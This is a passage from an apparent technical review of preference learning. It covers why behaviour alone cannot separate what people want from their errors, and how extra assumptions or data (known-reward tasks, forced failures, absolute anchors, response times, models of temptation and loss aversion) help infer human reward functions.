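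Even a small c can also matter. If each extra bit halves the prior, a 10-bit difference makes one explanation about 1,000 times as probable as another. So if the sensible pair were the simplest and the absurd ones were each 10 bits longer, the learner would strongly favour the sensible one. The NIPS reviewer raised a related concern that the constant in the submitted version could be large, and asked for an upper limit on it.

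Armstrong and Mindermann can therefore conclude that a learner would end up with an absurd pair only if the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the simplest one. They conjecture that it is, and support this with informal arguments. They say that formally defining "sensible" would probably already solve the problem of finding out what people want.

One of their arguments is that human biases take a lot of detail to describe. Ariely and colleagues found that the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, an effect called *anchoring*. A sensible pair has to specify how strong anchoring is in each case, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need almost no such detail, because the first two contain no error and the anti-greedy one contains the same amount at every step.

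This shows that the sensible pair is complex, but the behaviour is complex too. A complete policy already includes what people pay for chocolate and wine after seeing various numbers. The conjecture holds only if dividing behaviour into wants and errors takes a lot of information beyond the behaviour itself.

Their evidence about disagreement is more directly relevant. Miller (1984) found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviours in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky (1974) asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices violate expected utility theory. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. More behavioural data might not have resolved this disagreement, because it was about what people ought to choose. The evidence suggests that the division between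 what people want and how they err depends partly on who makes it, but gives no estimate of how many extra bits are needed.

Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that thinkers have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one. This is weak evidence, since physicists have not found a complete theory of the universe either, and few conclude from this that simplicity is a poor guide in physics.

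The conjecture seems plausible to me in the sense that matters for engineering, but it remains a conjecture.

 

Each possible explanation of a person's behaviour pairs what they want with how they err. If two pairs predict the same behaviour, their relative odds stay as the learner's prior set them, however much behaviour the learner observes.

When two theories of what people want predict the same behaviour, the choice between them still matters, because a system that acts on the wrong one will do different things from a system that acts on the right one. In physics, the choice between theories with identical predictions hardly matters. In the post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could favour Einstein's theory over this one, but an engineer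 could calculate an orbit equally well with either.

A comment on the post gives the example of a man who drinks coffee every morning and has never tried heroin. One theory is that he would rather not drink coffee but can't wake up without it. Another is that he wants heroin and is making a mistake by not taking it. His behaviour after trying it would seem to confirm this. With a suitable model of his errors, each theory fits everything he does, but a system that tried to help him would act very differently under each theory.

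### A biased user in another world

Armstrong and Mindermann's learner knows the person's surroundings completely. Real systems often lack this knowledge, which creates another way to confuse wants with errors. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse a user who repeatedly chooses among several options, such as different advisers. Each option succeeds with a fixed probability that the user has to learn by trying it. An observer sees which option the user picks, but not whether it succeeded or whether the user thought it did.

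The user wants successes but perceives them through a fixed bias. They perceive a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. An option that really succeeds with probability μ therefore appears to succeed with probability

$$\nu = u\mu + v(1 - \mu)$$

Suppose u = 0.2 and v = 0.9, so that the user misreads most results.

| | True success rate μ | Calculation | Apparent success rate ν |
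|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.34 |
| Option 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6 | 0.62 |

Option 1 is twice as good, but option 2 looks better to the user, who comes to favour it. An unbiased user would do the same if the true rates were 0.34 and 0.62. Biechy and colleagues prove that every possible sequence of choices has the same probability for both users.

The proof goes round by round. Both users start with the same beliefs and choose by Thompson sampling, which means they draw one plausible success rate for each option from their current beliefs and pick the option with the highest draw. In the first round, therefore, both pick any given option with the same probability. Whichever option they pick, both perceive a success with probability ν, and both update their beliefs correctly on what they perceived. So they enter the second round with the same distribution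 of beliefs, and the same argument applies to each later round.

An observer who initially thinks the user is equally likely to be biased or unbiased will still think so after a million rounds. In simulations of six settings, a classifier trained to identify which of the two users had made 500 rounds of choices was right 49.5% to 50.3% of the time. But the right recommendation is option 1 for the biased user and option 2 for the unbiased one.

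The example depends on a rather strange bias. Rewriting the formula as ν = v + (u − v)μ shows that the order of the options reverses only if v is greater than u, meaning the user is more likely to perceive a success after a failure than after a success. With u = 0.75 and v = 0.15, the apparent rates are 0.63 and 0.39, so the observer would recommend the right option, though they still couldn't tell whether this user is biased.

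A more ordinary bias can reverse the order if it affects some options more than others. The proof still works as long as the bias does not change over time. Suppose a cautious adviser is right 80% of the time and a confident one 60% of the time. If the user judges the cautious adviser accurately but mistakes 70% of the confident adviser's failures for successes, the confident adviser appears to be right 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 88% of the time.

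The setting has only two outcomes, options that never change and a user who follows one particular rule. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that real people have habits, changing goals and attitudes to risk, and they tested the theorem only on simulated users. The result also depends on hiding the outcomes from the observer. In the simulations, an observer who saw the true outcomes could tell the users apart, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's learner has no such missing data to obtain.

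The theorem doesn't cover biases that depend on what the user already believes, such as confirmation bias, where people discount bad results from an option they expect to be good. Biechy and colleagues show that this can trap a user permanently. In 1,824 of 4,000 simulated runs, the user got stuck on an option that succeeded half the time, although a better one was available. It is still an open question whether an observer could identify this kind of bias by watching alone, but the paper shows that deliberate interventions can reveal it under certain conditions.

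### How people seem to manage it

People often agree when they infer what others want. For example, almost everyone regards anchoring as a bias, and hardly anyone says they want to pay more for something because of the digits in their social security number. This agreement seems to contradict the claim that behaviour alone cannot separate wants from errors.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem also applies to human observers, so people who agree must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*. In the post *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong defines one as an assumption that distinguishes between two planner-reward pairs that produce the same policy. Both pairs predict the same behaviour, so no observation of behaviour could supply the assumption.

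This reply explains how people can agree, but agreement doesn't show that their assumptions are right. Armstrong thinks normative assumptions are neither right nor wrong, because they are part of the definition of what a person wants. On his view, we can only ask whether the definition gives results we accept. A commenter on the post objected that this presupposes there are no independent moral facts. The theorem does not depend on that claim.

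Human planners are not arbitrary. Nobody reliably does the opposite of what they want, and a creature that did would not live long, so it is reasonable to reject the anti-greedy planner. But doing so means making an assumption about the planner, which the theorem shows a learner needs. This assumption is still not enough to identify what people want, because every row in the earlier table of bonuses for confident answers describes a fairly ordinary person and fits the same 73%.

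One could try to derive a stronger assumption from evolution by treating biases as shortcuts that were efficient in our ancestors' environments. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice. It would also require human goals to be roughly the same as what evolution optimises for, which they reject.

A NIPS reviewer argued that existing methods work well despite the ambiguity, and Armstrong and Mindermann agree that they can do so on many well-specified problems. If a robot only has to copy a competent driver, the greedy pair in the table above is good enough, since it rewards doing whatever the driver does. The ambiguity matters when a system is supposed to do better than the person, because it must then decide which parts of the person's behaviour were mistakes.

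### Asking people, or looking inside their heads

What people say they want is also behaviour, produced by the same planner that turns their wants into actions, so asking them does not by itself settle what they want. Armstrong's post gives the example of someone who says they are happy when given a sword and unhappy when given an iPhone. They may prefer the sword and be honest about it, or they may prefer the iPhone and want to hide this.

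Suppose we add the normative assumption that such statements reveal which gift a person prefers. Then this person prefers the sword, though it is still possible, if odd, that they wanted to lie about it and failed. If we also see them trying to get the sword whenever they can, the simplest explanation consistent with the assumption is that they are rational. So simplicity becomes useful once the learner combines it with a normative assumption.

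Armstrong thinks this assumption is only partly right. People say they love a present when the relative who gave it is watching, so a learner would need to know when to believe them. Specifying that in detail brings back much of the complexity the assumption was meant to avoid.

Information about how a person thinks could also help, as Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate with a poker player who holds a very strong hand and calls a confident bet from her opponent, Bob. She may want to win money and have inferred from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have inferred from his confidence that his hand is stronger. She takes the same action in both cases, even though her reward functions are exact opposites.

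If she were a computer program, reading the code would show whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she called because she expected to win or to lose. Her policy doesn't contain this information, so the theorem doesn't rule out using it. However, the reader would have to know that a variable called "probability of winning" represents that probability. Brains don't have labelled variables, and deciding which brain activity counts as a want or a belief also requires assumptions.

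These assumptions could still be much simpler than the wants they help to identify. In *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, Armstrong argues that a short procedure can sometimes extract a very complicated reward function from an agent, because it only has to specify where to look. A procedure for people would only have to work on people, so its designers could build in what they know about how human minds work.

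## What extra assumptions or data let wants and errors be told apart?

To separate an evaluator's wants from her errors, a learner needs something besides more choices of the same kind. For example, it could use her behaviour on tasks where it already knows what she wants, her reactions to failure, or the time she takes to choose. Researchers have worked out what several such additions can reveal, mostly using mathematics and simulated people.

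### Measuring errors where the wants are known

Suppose developers want to know how much of answer A's 73% share came from its confident tone. They could show evaluators pairs of equally accurate answers to checkable factual questions, where only one answer in each pair sounds confident. If evaluators choose the confident answer 69% of the time, and accuracy is all they want on these questions, then the bonus for sounding confident is ln(0.69/0.31) ≈ 0.8. The learner can subtract this bonus on questions that nobody can check, which cuts A's lead from 1.0 to 0.2.

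In this example the developers already suspect a particular bias. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, were worried about choosing the wrong bias, so they tried to learn the whole planner, the mapping from wants to behaviour, from data. For example, a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Psychologists call this kind of underestimate the planning fallacy. A learner that assumes impatience instead might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and a system acting on this could delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

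Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks. This does not rule out that the person wants the opposite of what they pursue, so the researchers also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner knows the person's reward function on some of the tasks.

They tested both versions on simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids, in which seven squares carried positive or negative rewards. One simulated person planned optimally, one was short-sighted, one overestimated the chance that its moves would succeed, and one underestimated it. Two more overvalued immediate rewards: a naive one, which gave in to a small reward on the way to a large one, and a sophisticated one, which foresaw the temptation and took a longer, more dangerous path around it. Each of the six also had a noisy version.

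The learner represented the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. When rewards were known for 7,000 grids, it trained the network on those grids, then held the network fixed and searched for the reward functions that best explained behaviour on another 1,000. When no rewards were known, it first trained the network to imitate optimal planners, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour. The score is the reward a system would obtain by acting on the inferred reward function, as a share of the best possible reward.

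| How the learner models the planner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumes it is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumes it is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learns it, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learns it, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learns it from scratch, with no rewards known | 2.6% |

The bottom row shows the impossibility result in practice. This learner assumed only that people plan consistently, and the rewards it inferred were almost worthless, yet it predicted behaviour best. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, it predicted 72% of the optimal person's actions, compared with 64% for the learner that started from an optimal planner.

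The gains in the middle of the table are modest because a neural network only approximates planning. The system scored 98% for the optimal person and 96% for the naive one when it used an exact planner that assumed optimality, while the network trained on known rewards scored 87% and 91%. So an exact model that was slightly wrong could beat a flexible one that had learned the bias. But the exact planner's score fell to 9% for a person who was optimal apart from noise. Shah and colleagues conclude that learners need a middle ground between learning everything from data and building in known biases.

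Real people may not meet the assumptions either. Shah and colleagues think people probably have different biases on different tasks. If so, an evaluator's bonus for confident answers could be 0.8 on geography and 1.5 on medicine. The assumption that people are nearly optimal also favours treating the whole bonus as something the evaluator wants, because choosing confident answers is not a mistake if she likes them.

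### Making an option fail on purpose

A learner can also change what happens to a person and observe how they respond. Biechy and colleagues proved that some biased users make exactly the same recorded choices as unbiased users in a different world. They also designed an experiment to detect confirmation bias.

The user in this experiment always recognises an adviser's successes. The more she trusts an adviser, however, the less likely she is to notice its failures. If she expects an adviser to succeed with probability m, the chance that she notices a failure is at most

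$$C\,(1-m)^p, \qquad C > 0,\ p > 1$$

The observer picks an adviser the user trusts and makes it fail many times in a row. Suppose the user trusts it as much as if she had seen it succeed five times and fail once, so she expects it to succeed 5/6, or 83%, of the time. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user expects it to succeed 5/22, or 23%, of the time. A user who mistook all 16 failures for successes expects 21/22, or 95%. If the other advisers look about 35% reliable, the unbiased user will probably switch and the biased one will almost certainly stay, so the user's next choice is evidence of whether she is biased.

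Biechy and colleagues prove that, if the user trusts the adviser enough at the start, this single choice identifies her to within any target error rate after a finite number of forced failures. For the example above and an error rate of 10%, their formula gives 260 failures. This is far more than were needed in simulations, where 16 were enough to identify 95% of users correctly.

In that version of the test, the observer also forces the user to keep choosing the failing adviser. In a non-coercive version, the user chooses freely and the observer intervenes only when the user picks the suspect adviser. This version took 27 rounds instead of 16, but unbiased users soon stopped choosing that adviser and so had an average of 9.6 forced failures instead of 16.1.

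The simulated bias was extreme. With the settings used (C = 0.01 and p = 2), a user who expects an 83% success rate notices about one failure in 3,600. The test also worked for some much milder biases. When the user initially noticed one failure in 12, the coercive version reached the target in 18 rounds and the non-coercive version in 34. When she initially noticed one in nine, the coercive version took 24 rounds, and the non-coercive version had not reached the target after 600.

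The test depends on the bias growing with the user's trust. A user might instead have a fixed bias, missing half of all successes but never mistaking a failure for a success. An adviser that is right 80% of the time then seems to her to be right 40% of the time. Forcing failures can't distinguish her from an unbiased user whose adviser really is right 40% of the time, because both see every forced failure as a failure and lose the same amount of trust. A user who mistakes some failures for successes perceives the forced failures differently from an unbiased user. Biechy and colleagues note that the two users are then no longer equivalent, but they don't calculate how well a test could use this difference to tell them apart.

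They also consider even 16 consecutive failures far too disruptive for a real product, and they would prohibit observers from fabricating outcomes. They suggest testing only in low-stakes settings, with people who have consented and can verify the evidence against their beliefs.

A user's persistence is also hard to interpret. The model assumes that she wants only successes, so if she stays with a failing adviser because she enjoys his company, the test will classify her as biased.

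### Asking whether an answer is good enough

Comparisons show which of two answers people prefer, but not how good either one is. They also give little information about why evaluators disagree. A 60–40 split might mean that everyone finds the answers nearly equal, or that people have strong and opposite views. In either case, the noisy-rational model can represent the split only as a small reward gap.

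Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, instead give each answer a bell curve of rewards with mean r and spread s. The probability of preferring A to B is then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. This model goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. As with the noisy-rational model, comparisons alone cannot fix the level of the rewards or their scale, which here includes the scale of the spreads.

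To fix both, Fang and colleagues add two *anchors*, which are absolute thresholds that an answer may or may not reach. For instance, evaluators could judge whether an answer is acceptable and whether it is good. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the rewards needed to pass the lower and the higher threshold, let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of judgements that say an answer passes them, and let z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂). Two equations with two unknowns then give

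$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

Here are two answers with "acceptable" set at 0 and "good" at 1.

| | Judged acceptable | Judged good | Mean r | Spread s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 84% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Answer 2 | 98% | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |

Evaluators who compared these two answers directly would split evenly. But answer 1 falls below the acceptable level in 16% of judgements, and answer 2 in only 2%. This difference matters to a developer who wants to avoid answers that some people find unacceptable.

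This method recovers the level and spread of people's judgements, but not which part is error. If evaluators also add 0.8 to a confident answer when they grade it by itself, the answer's inferred mean will be 0.8 too high. The spread also doesn't distinguish people who want different things from people who make different mistakes. The method helps with a bias only if absolute judgements are less prone to it than comparisons.

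The experiments do not test whether human grades have this advantage. Existing datasets often lack absolute judgements, so Fang and colleagues generated the anchor labels from other reward models and language-model judges' scores. They report better reward models on four datasets in which preferences diverge. This is evidence that the extra labels are useful, but the anchors depend on an automatic judge's scale.

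### Timing the choice

People tend to decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the options seem nearly equal. The *drift-diffusion model* explains this by assuming that people accumulate noisy evidence until they have enough to decide. The running total starts at zero and drifts at an average rate equal to the reward gap Δ = r(A) − r(B). The person chooses A when the total reaches +a and B when it reaches −a. A cautious person has a larger a, so they wait for more evidence.

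Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple version of the model in which the noise has a fixed size. The choice probability and the mean decision time are

$$P(A) = \operatorname{logistic}(2a\Delta), \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{a \tanh(a\Delta)}{\Delta}$$

The first formula is the noisy-rational model with β = 2a, so the rationality parameter β measures caution in this model. Choices identify only the product of caution and the reward gap, but decision times can separate these two factors.

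| | Boundary a | Reward gap Δ | Chooses A | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty evaluator | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Cautious evaluator | 2 | 0.25 | 73% | 3.70 |

The hasty evaluator cares twice as much about the difference between the answers, but both evaluators choose A equally often, so telling them apart requires their decision times. If each choice of A scores +1 and each choice of B scores −1, both evaluators average 0.46. Dividing this average by the mean decision time gives Δ/a, which is 0.5 for the hasty evaluator and 0.125 for the cautious one. The choice rate gives aΔ, which is 0.5 for both. Multiplying Δ/a by aΔ gives Δ², so the gap Δ is 0.5 for the hasty evaluator and 0.25 for the cautious one.

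Knowing how cautious an evaluator is (a) does little to improve the inferred ranking when there is only one evaluator and their caution never changes, because a learner that doesn't know a can still recover the reward function up to a scale factor that depends on a. It matters more when a learner pools several evaluators, because treating a cautious person's choices like a hasty person's exaggerates how much the cautious person cares.

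Decision times also help when the choices are nearly unanimous. If a = 1, an evaluator chooses the better answer 99.8% of the time when the gap is 3 and 99.995% of the time when it is 5. Telling these rates apart would take thousands of comparisons. The mean decision times, 0.33 and 0.20, are much easier to distinguish. In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this information to speed up learning when an algorithm chooses which comparisons to show. They believed they were the first to use response times in this kind of problem.

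Sawarni and colleagues extended the idea to comparisons that the learner doesn't choose, which is closer to how developers train language models. They prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of an option's features, the error of an estimate based on choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their estimate grows far more slowly. Their method first estimates the mean time for each comparison, and they designed it so that small errors in this estimate have a much smaller effect on the inferred reward. They tested it on a dataset of about 500,000 generated images, but used an existing scoring model as the true reward and simulated both the choices and the times. The test therefore shows that the method works if people follow the drift-diffusion model, but doesn't show how closely people follow it.

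When evaluators judge text, their response times include reading time, which depends on the length of the answer and the evaluator's reading speed, however strongly the evaluator feels about the answer. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses only the order of the times, and only within groups where the times are comparable. If one evaluator takes 1.2 seconds over one comparison and 2.3 seconds over another, the method learns a larger reward gap for the first. It never compares either time with those of a slower evaluator.

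Kaufmann and colleagues tested a method that learns from response times as well as choices. In simulations where groups differed in speed, it needed 61% to 83% as much data to match a learner that used choices alone. The advantage disappeared when they shuffled the simulated response times, so it came from the information in them. On language-model data, they measured the strength of a preference by how much annotators agreed, not by how long they took.

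None of this shows whether a strong preference is a want or a bias. If A is better by 0.2 and its confident tone adds 0.8, the evidence drifts towards A at a rate of 1.0. An evaluator who prefers A by 1.0, with no bias from tone, makes the same choices at the same speed.

### Watching people find out what they like

Some errors disappear with experience. Someone new to a film service may try several genres before settling on thrillers, and an algorithm that treats all her choices as equally informed will get her preferences wrong. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* asks what an observer can infer from the choices of a person who is still learning, without seeing how much she enjoyed each film.

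The answer depends on how the person learns. If she is a *no-regret* learner, her average shortfall compared with always choosing the best option shrinks to zero over time. An observer can then do well by predicting that she likes whatever she chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from acting on these predictions exceeds her total shortfall by at most 1.

That identifies her favourite genre, but not how she ranks the others. Suppose she watches only thrillers from the start. She has no regret whether she enjoys only thrillers or enjoys every genre equally. The observer cannot tell which is true, however long they watch her, but the difference matters once the service runs out of thrillers.

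The other possibility is that she chooses noisily throughout, according to her current estimate of how much she likes each genre, and that these estimates approach the truth. Her less frequent choices then carry information too. If p(a) is the share of times she has chosen option a, the observer can estimate its reward relative to the average option as

$$R(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log p(a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a'} \log p(a')\right)$$

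where n is the number of options. If she ends up watching thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, and β = 1, the estimates are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96.

Her early exploration distorts these shares, but the distortion shrinks as she watches more films. If she tries all three genres equally for her first 30 films and then follows the 60–30–10 pattern, thrillers will make up about 47% of her first 60 films and almost 60% of her first 3,000. The paper proves that the observer's average error shrinks to zero under these assumptions, though the guarantee is weaker when she chooses some options very rarely. It contains no experiments, and the formula uses the true β, which an observer would have to get from another source.

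This approach also assumes that the user's mistakes are temporary. If confirmation bias keeps a user with an inferior adviser, the observer will infer that she prefers that adviser. Likewise, if an evaluator never stops overrating confident answers, the observer will infer that the evaluator wants confidence.

### Saying which assumption does the work

Armstrong responds to the impossibility result by writing the normative assumptions down, so that we can see where two reasonable assumptions conflict. Suppose an evaluator gives confident answers a bonus, and when someone points this out, she says she is happy to keep doing it. Everything she has done and said fits two different assumptions. One is that people want whatever they endorse after learning about an influence on their choices, which makes the bonus part of her reward function. The other is that people want only accuracy on factual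 questions, which makes the bonus an error.

The methods above each contain a similar assumption, even when their mathematics doesn't mention it.

| Added information | What it can separate | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour on tasks with known rewards | A consistent error from a want | What people want on those tasks |
| Reactions to forced failures | Confirmation bias from accurate perception | That the person wants only success |
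| Two absolute thresholds | The level and spread of judgements, which comparisons leave open | That the judgements report what people want |
| Decision times | Caution from strength of preference | That whatever speeds up a choice is a want |
| Choices over a period of learning | Early experiments from settled tastes | That people settle on what they want |

Data can settle much of the middle column. Researchers can find out whether an evaluator is cautious, or fails to notice an adviser's mistakes, without any view of what she ought to want, because these are factual questions about her psychology. They make the normative assumption when they treat what remains, such as the drift towards an answer or the taste she settles on, as her reward function, and all of these methods include that step.

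However, some of these assumptions are more controversial than others. Of these methods, only the tasks with known rewards would let us directly measure the bonus evaluators give to confident answers and count it as an error. This assumes that evaluators want accurate answers to factual questions, which few people would dispute. Subtracting the same bonus from their choices between two poems is harder to justify, because a confident voice may be part of what they enjoy.

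## How can a known bias be written into the model?

Developers who know how people err can build the error into the model of judgement. They write a forward model that predicts a person's choices from what the person wants, taking the bias into account. The learner then inverts this model by trying many candidate reward functions and giving more probability to those that best predict the person's actual choices. Subtracting a known bonus for confident answers was a simple case. Researchers have built similar models of temptation and the fear of losses, and have also tried a cruder correction that only adjusts how much weight the learner gives each piece of feedback.

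### Temptation

Most reward inference assumes that each day of delay multiplies the value of a reward by the same discount factor, γ. A prominent psychological alternative is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward r that arrives after D days is now worth

$$V = \frac{r}{1 + kD}$$

where k measures impatience. Take k = 1 and a choice between 5 units and 8 units that arrive two days later.

| | Value of the 5 units | Value of the 8 units |
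|---|---|---|
| The 5 units are 1 day away | 5/2 = 2.50 | 8/4 = 2.00 |
| The 5 units are 11 days away | 5/12 ≈ 0.42 | 8/14 ≈ 0.57 |

The person prefers the larger of two rewards while both are far off, then switches to the smaller, earlier one when it is close. A constant daily discount factor γ cannot produce this switch, because adding ten days to both delays multiplies both values by γ¹⁰ and leaves their order unchanged. A learner that assumes a constant factor has to treat one of the two choices as a mistake.

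*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) builds hyperbolic discounting into a learner that watches someone walk through a small town to lunch. Suppose, as in the numbers above, that donuts are worth 5 to her and a vegetarian café is worth 8, and that the direct route to the café passes a donut shop two steps before the café. From 11 steps away she prefers the café, but one step from the shop she prefers donuts.

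Her choice of route depends on whether she foresees this. A *naive* person assumes that her later self will weigh the options as she does now, so she takes the direct route to the café and ends up eating donuts. A *sophisticated* person knows that she would give in. If a detour around the shop adds two steps, the café is worth 8/16 = 0.50 to her at the outset. The direct route is worth only 0.42, because it leads to donuts, so she takes the detour.

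The naive person's walk limits how much the café could be worth to her. With k = 1 and donuts worth 5, she would set off for the café only if it were worth more than 5.8 to her, and she would give in only if it were worth less than 10. With k = 0.1, the café would have to be worth between 5.5 and 5.9. Because this range depends on k, the learner has to infer her wants and her impatience together. Evans and colleagues also include in the inference her beliefs, how noisy her choices are, and whether she is naive, sophisticated or does not discount at all.

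Her beliefs matter because they could also explain the detour. Suppose it passes a closed noodle shop. She may have been avoiding the donuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The learner keeps both possibilities, but it assigns a high value to noodles only in the explanations where she thought the shop was open.

In one of the paper's examples, someone eats donuts on two trips and takes the detour to the café on a third. A learner that includes temptation in its model gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café, while a learner that leaves it out infers that she prefers donuts and treats the café trip as noise.

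When Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, 54% inferred that she preferred the café. The reported margin of error is 7 points, so people may have been evenly split. A 59% probability also doesn't mean that 59% of observers would agree. Still, about half of them inferred a preference for the place she had chosen less often.

Observers also used temptation to explain single trips when they knew the walker's background. In one group, 120 people knew that she was well informed and had been seen going to the café before. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of the donut trip and avoiding it as the best explanation of the detour. Another 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations. They more often suggested that she was mistaken about which places were open or preferred one donut shop to the other. The learner's three highest-scoring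 explanations were the same as theirs.

This evidence shows that the learner reasons somewhat as people do, but not that either is right. Evans and colleagues say that later work should prioritize finding a standard other than human inference. Their model also makes the normative assumption that a person wants whatever she would value without discounting. They motivate it with the example of someone who smokes every day, regrets it and wishes to quit. The assumption suits the smoker, who agrees with it. But someone who changes her mind on the way to lunch, enjoys her donuts and regrets nothing takes the same walk as the naive person, so the learner would still conclude that she had probably given in to temptation.

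### Losses

Prospect theory treats outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point z₀, such as a person's current wealth. Its value function gives an outcome that lies x above or below this point the value

$$\text{gain of } x:\ \ x^{\alpha} \qquad\qquad \text{loss of } x:\ \ -\lambda\, x^{\alpha}$$

In their 1992 experiments with monetary gambles, Tversky and Kahneman found median values of α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. A gain of 100 is then worth about 57.5 and a loss of 100 about −129.5, which is 2.25 times as much. This greater sensitivity to losses, called *loss aversion*, explains why someone might refuse a coin toss that would win them 200 or lose them 100. The toss earns 50 on average, but the gain is worth only 105.9, which does not make up for the loss of −129.5 if the person gives both outcomes equal weight.

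Ho and Griffiths describe a test of such theories on more than 10,000 pairs of gambles. Given all the data, a neural network with no psychology built in predicted people's choices better than any existing psychological theory. A model that mixed several classic theories did equally well and needed far less data to reach high accuracy. So prospect theory is a useful part of a forward model of gambling, though not the most accurate model available.

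A network trained on gambles may fail on other kinds of choice. Ho and Griffiths suggest that for new settings it may help to derive biases from the limits on people's thinking. For example, someone who can imagine only a few outcomes of a gamble gets a steadier but biased estimate of its value by concentrating on the extreme ones. Such a theory could predict biases that nobody has catalogued yet.

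Prospect theory reached language-model training through Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation. Evaluators, instead of comparing answers, mark single answers as good or bad. For each answer, let r be the logarithm of how many times more likely the model has become to give it than before this training. The method then adjusts the model to raise the value

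$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D \operatorname{logistic}\big(\kappa\,(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if the answer is good} \\ \lambda_U \operatorname{logistic}\big(\kappa\,(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if the answer is bad} \end{cases}$$

where κ sets how quickly the curve flattens, and λ_D and λ_U set how heavily good and bad answers count. This keeps some parts of prospect theory and drops others.

| | Prospect theory | KTO |
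|---|---|---|
| Reference point | For example, current wealth | The average r of the model's own answers |
| Shape of the curve | Flattens as gains or losses grow | Flattens too, but with a logistic curve, which is easier to train with |
| Loss aversion | Losses count 2.25 times as much | Good and bad answers count equally by default |
| Distorted probabilities | Rare events get too much weight | Left out, as people never see the model's full range of answers |

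Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and in one test it scored 53.5% on a set of maths word problems, compared with 40.0% for DPO. Removing the reference point lowered KTO's score to 49.5%, and using a curve that didn't flatten for losses lowered it to 42.5%.

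Adding loss aversion, however, did not help. When bad answers counted twice as much as good ones, which is close to the human ratio, the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 52.6% to 30.5%. Ethayarajh and colleagues usually got the best results by giving good answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones. They suggest that giving bad answers more weight might suit tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad answers matters more.

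None of this tests whether people judge text the way KTO assumes. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that a value function for monetary gambles almost certainly does not describe how people perceive the quality of text. They also offer an explanation for KTO's success that does not depend on human psychology. The curve flattens at both ends, so answers with an extreme r have little effect on training, and some of those answers may be extreme only because somebody mislabelled them.

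*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) adapts the method to image generators, and *MR-Align* (2025) uses it to make reasoning models more factual. *MR-Align* describes the method as coping well with unequal numbers of good and bad labels. This advantage comes from handling each label separately, so it would remain even if people showed no loss aversion.

In the lunch example, Evans and colleagues treat temptation as an error and infer what the walker would value without it. KTO instead trains the language model to score well on the curved value function itself, as if the curve were part of what people want.

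Either treatment could be right for loss aversion. Someone who refuses the coin toss once may find that losing 100 hurts more than winning 200 pleases, and a system that accepted the bet for them would expose them to the pain they were trying to avoid. Refusing the same toss 100 times in a row is harder to defend, because accepting every toss would earn 5,000 on average, with less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of an overall loss. Loss aversion also looks like an error if it depends on whether someone describes the same outcome as a gain or a loss.

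An evaluator who penalises bad answers heavily may not be loss-averse in either sense. The harm from one piece of dangerous medical advice can outweigh the benefit of several pieces of good advice, so the heavy penalty may reflect the consequences. In that case, a learner that treated the penalty as a bias and corrected for it would make the system take more risks than the evaluator wants.

### How far to trust each piece of feedback

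Both models require a detailed account of the bias. A less demanding approach is to keep the noisy-rational model and change only the rationality parameter β, so that unreliable feedback counts for less.

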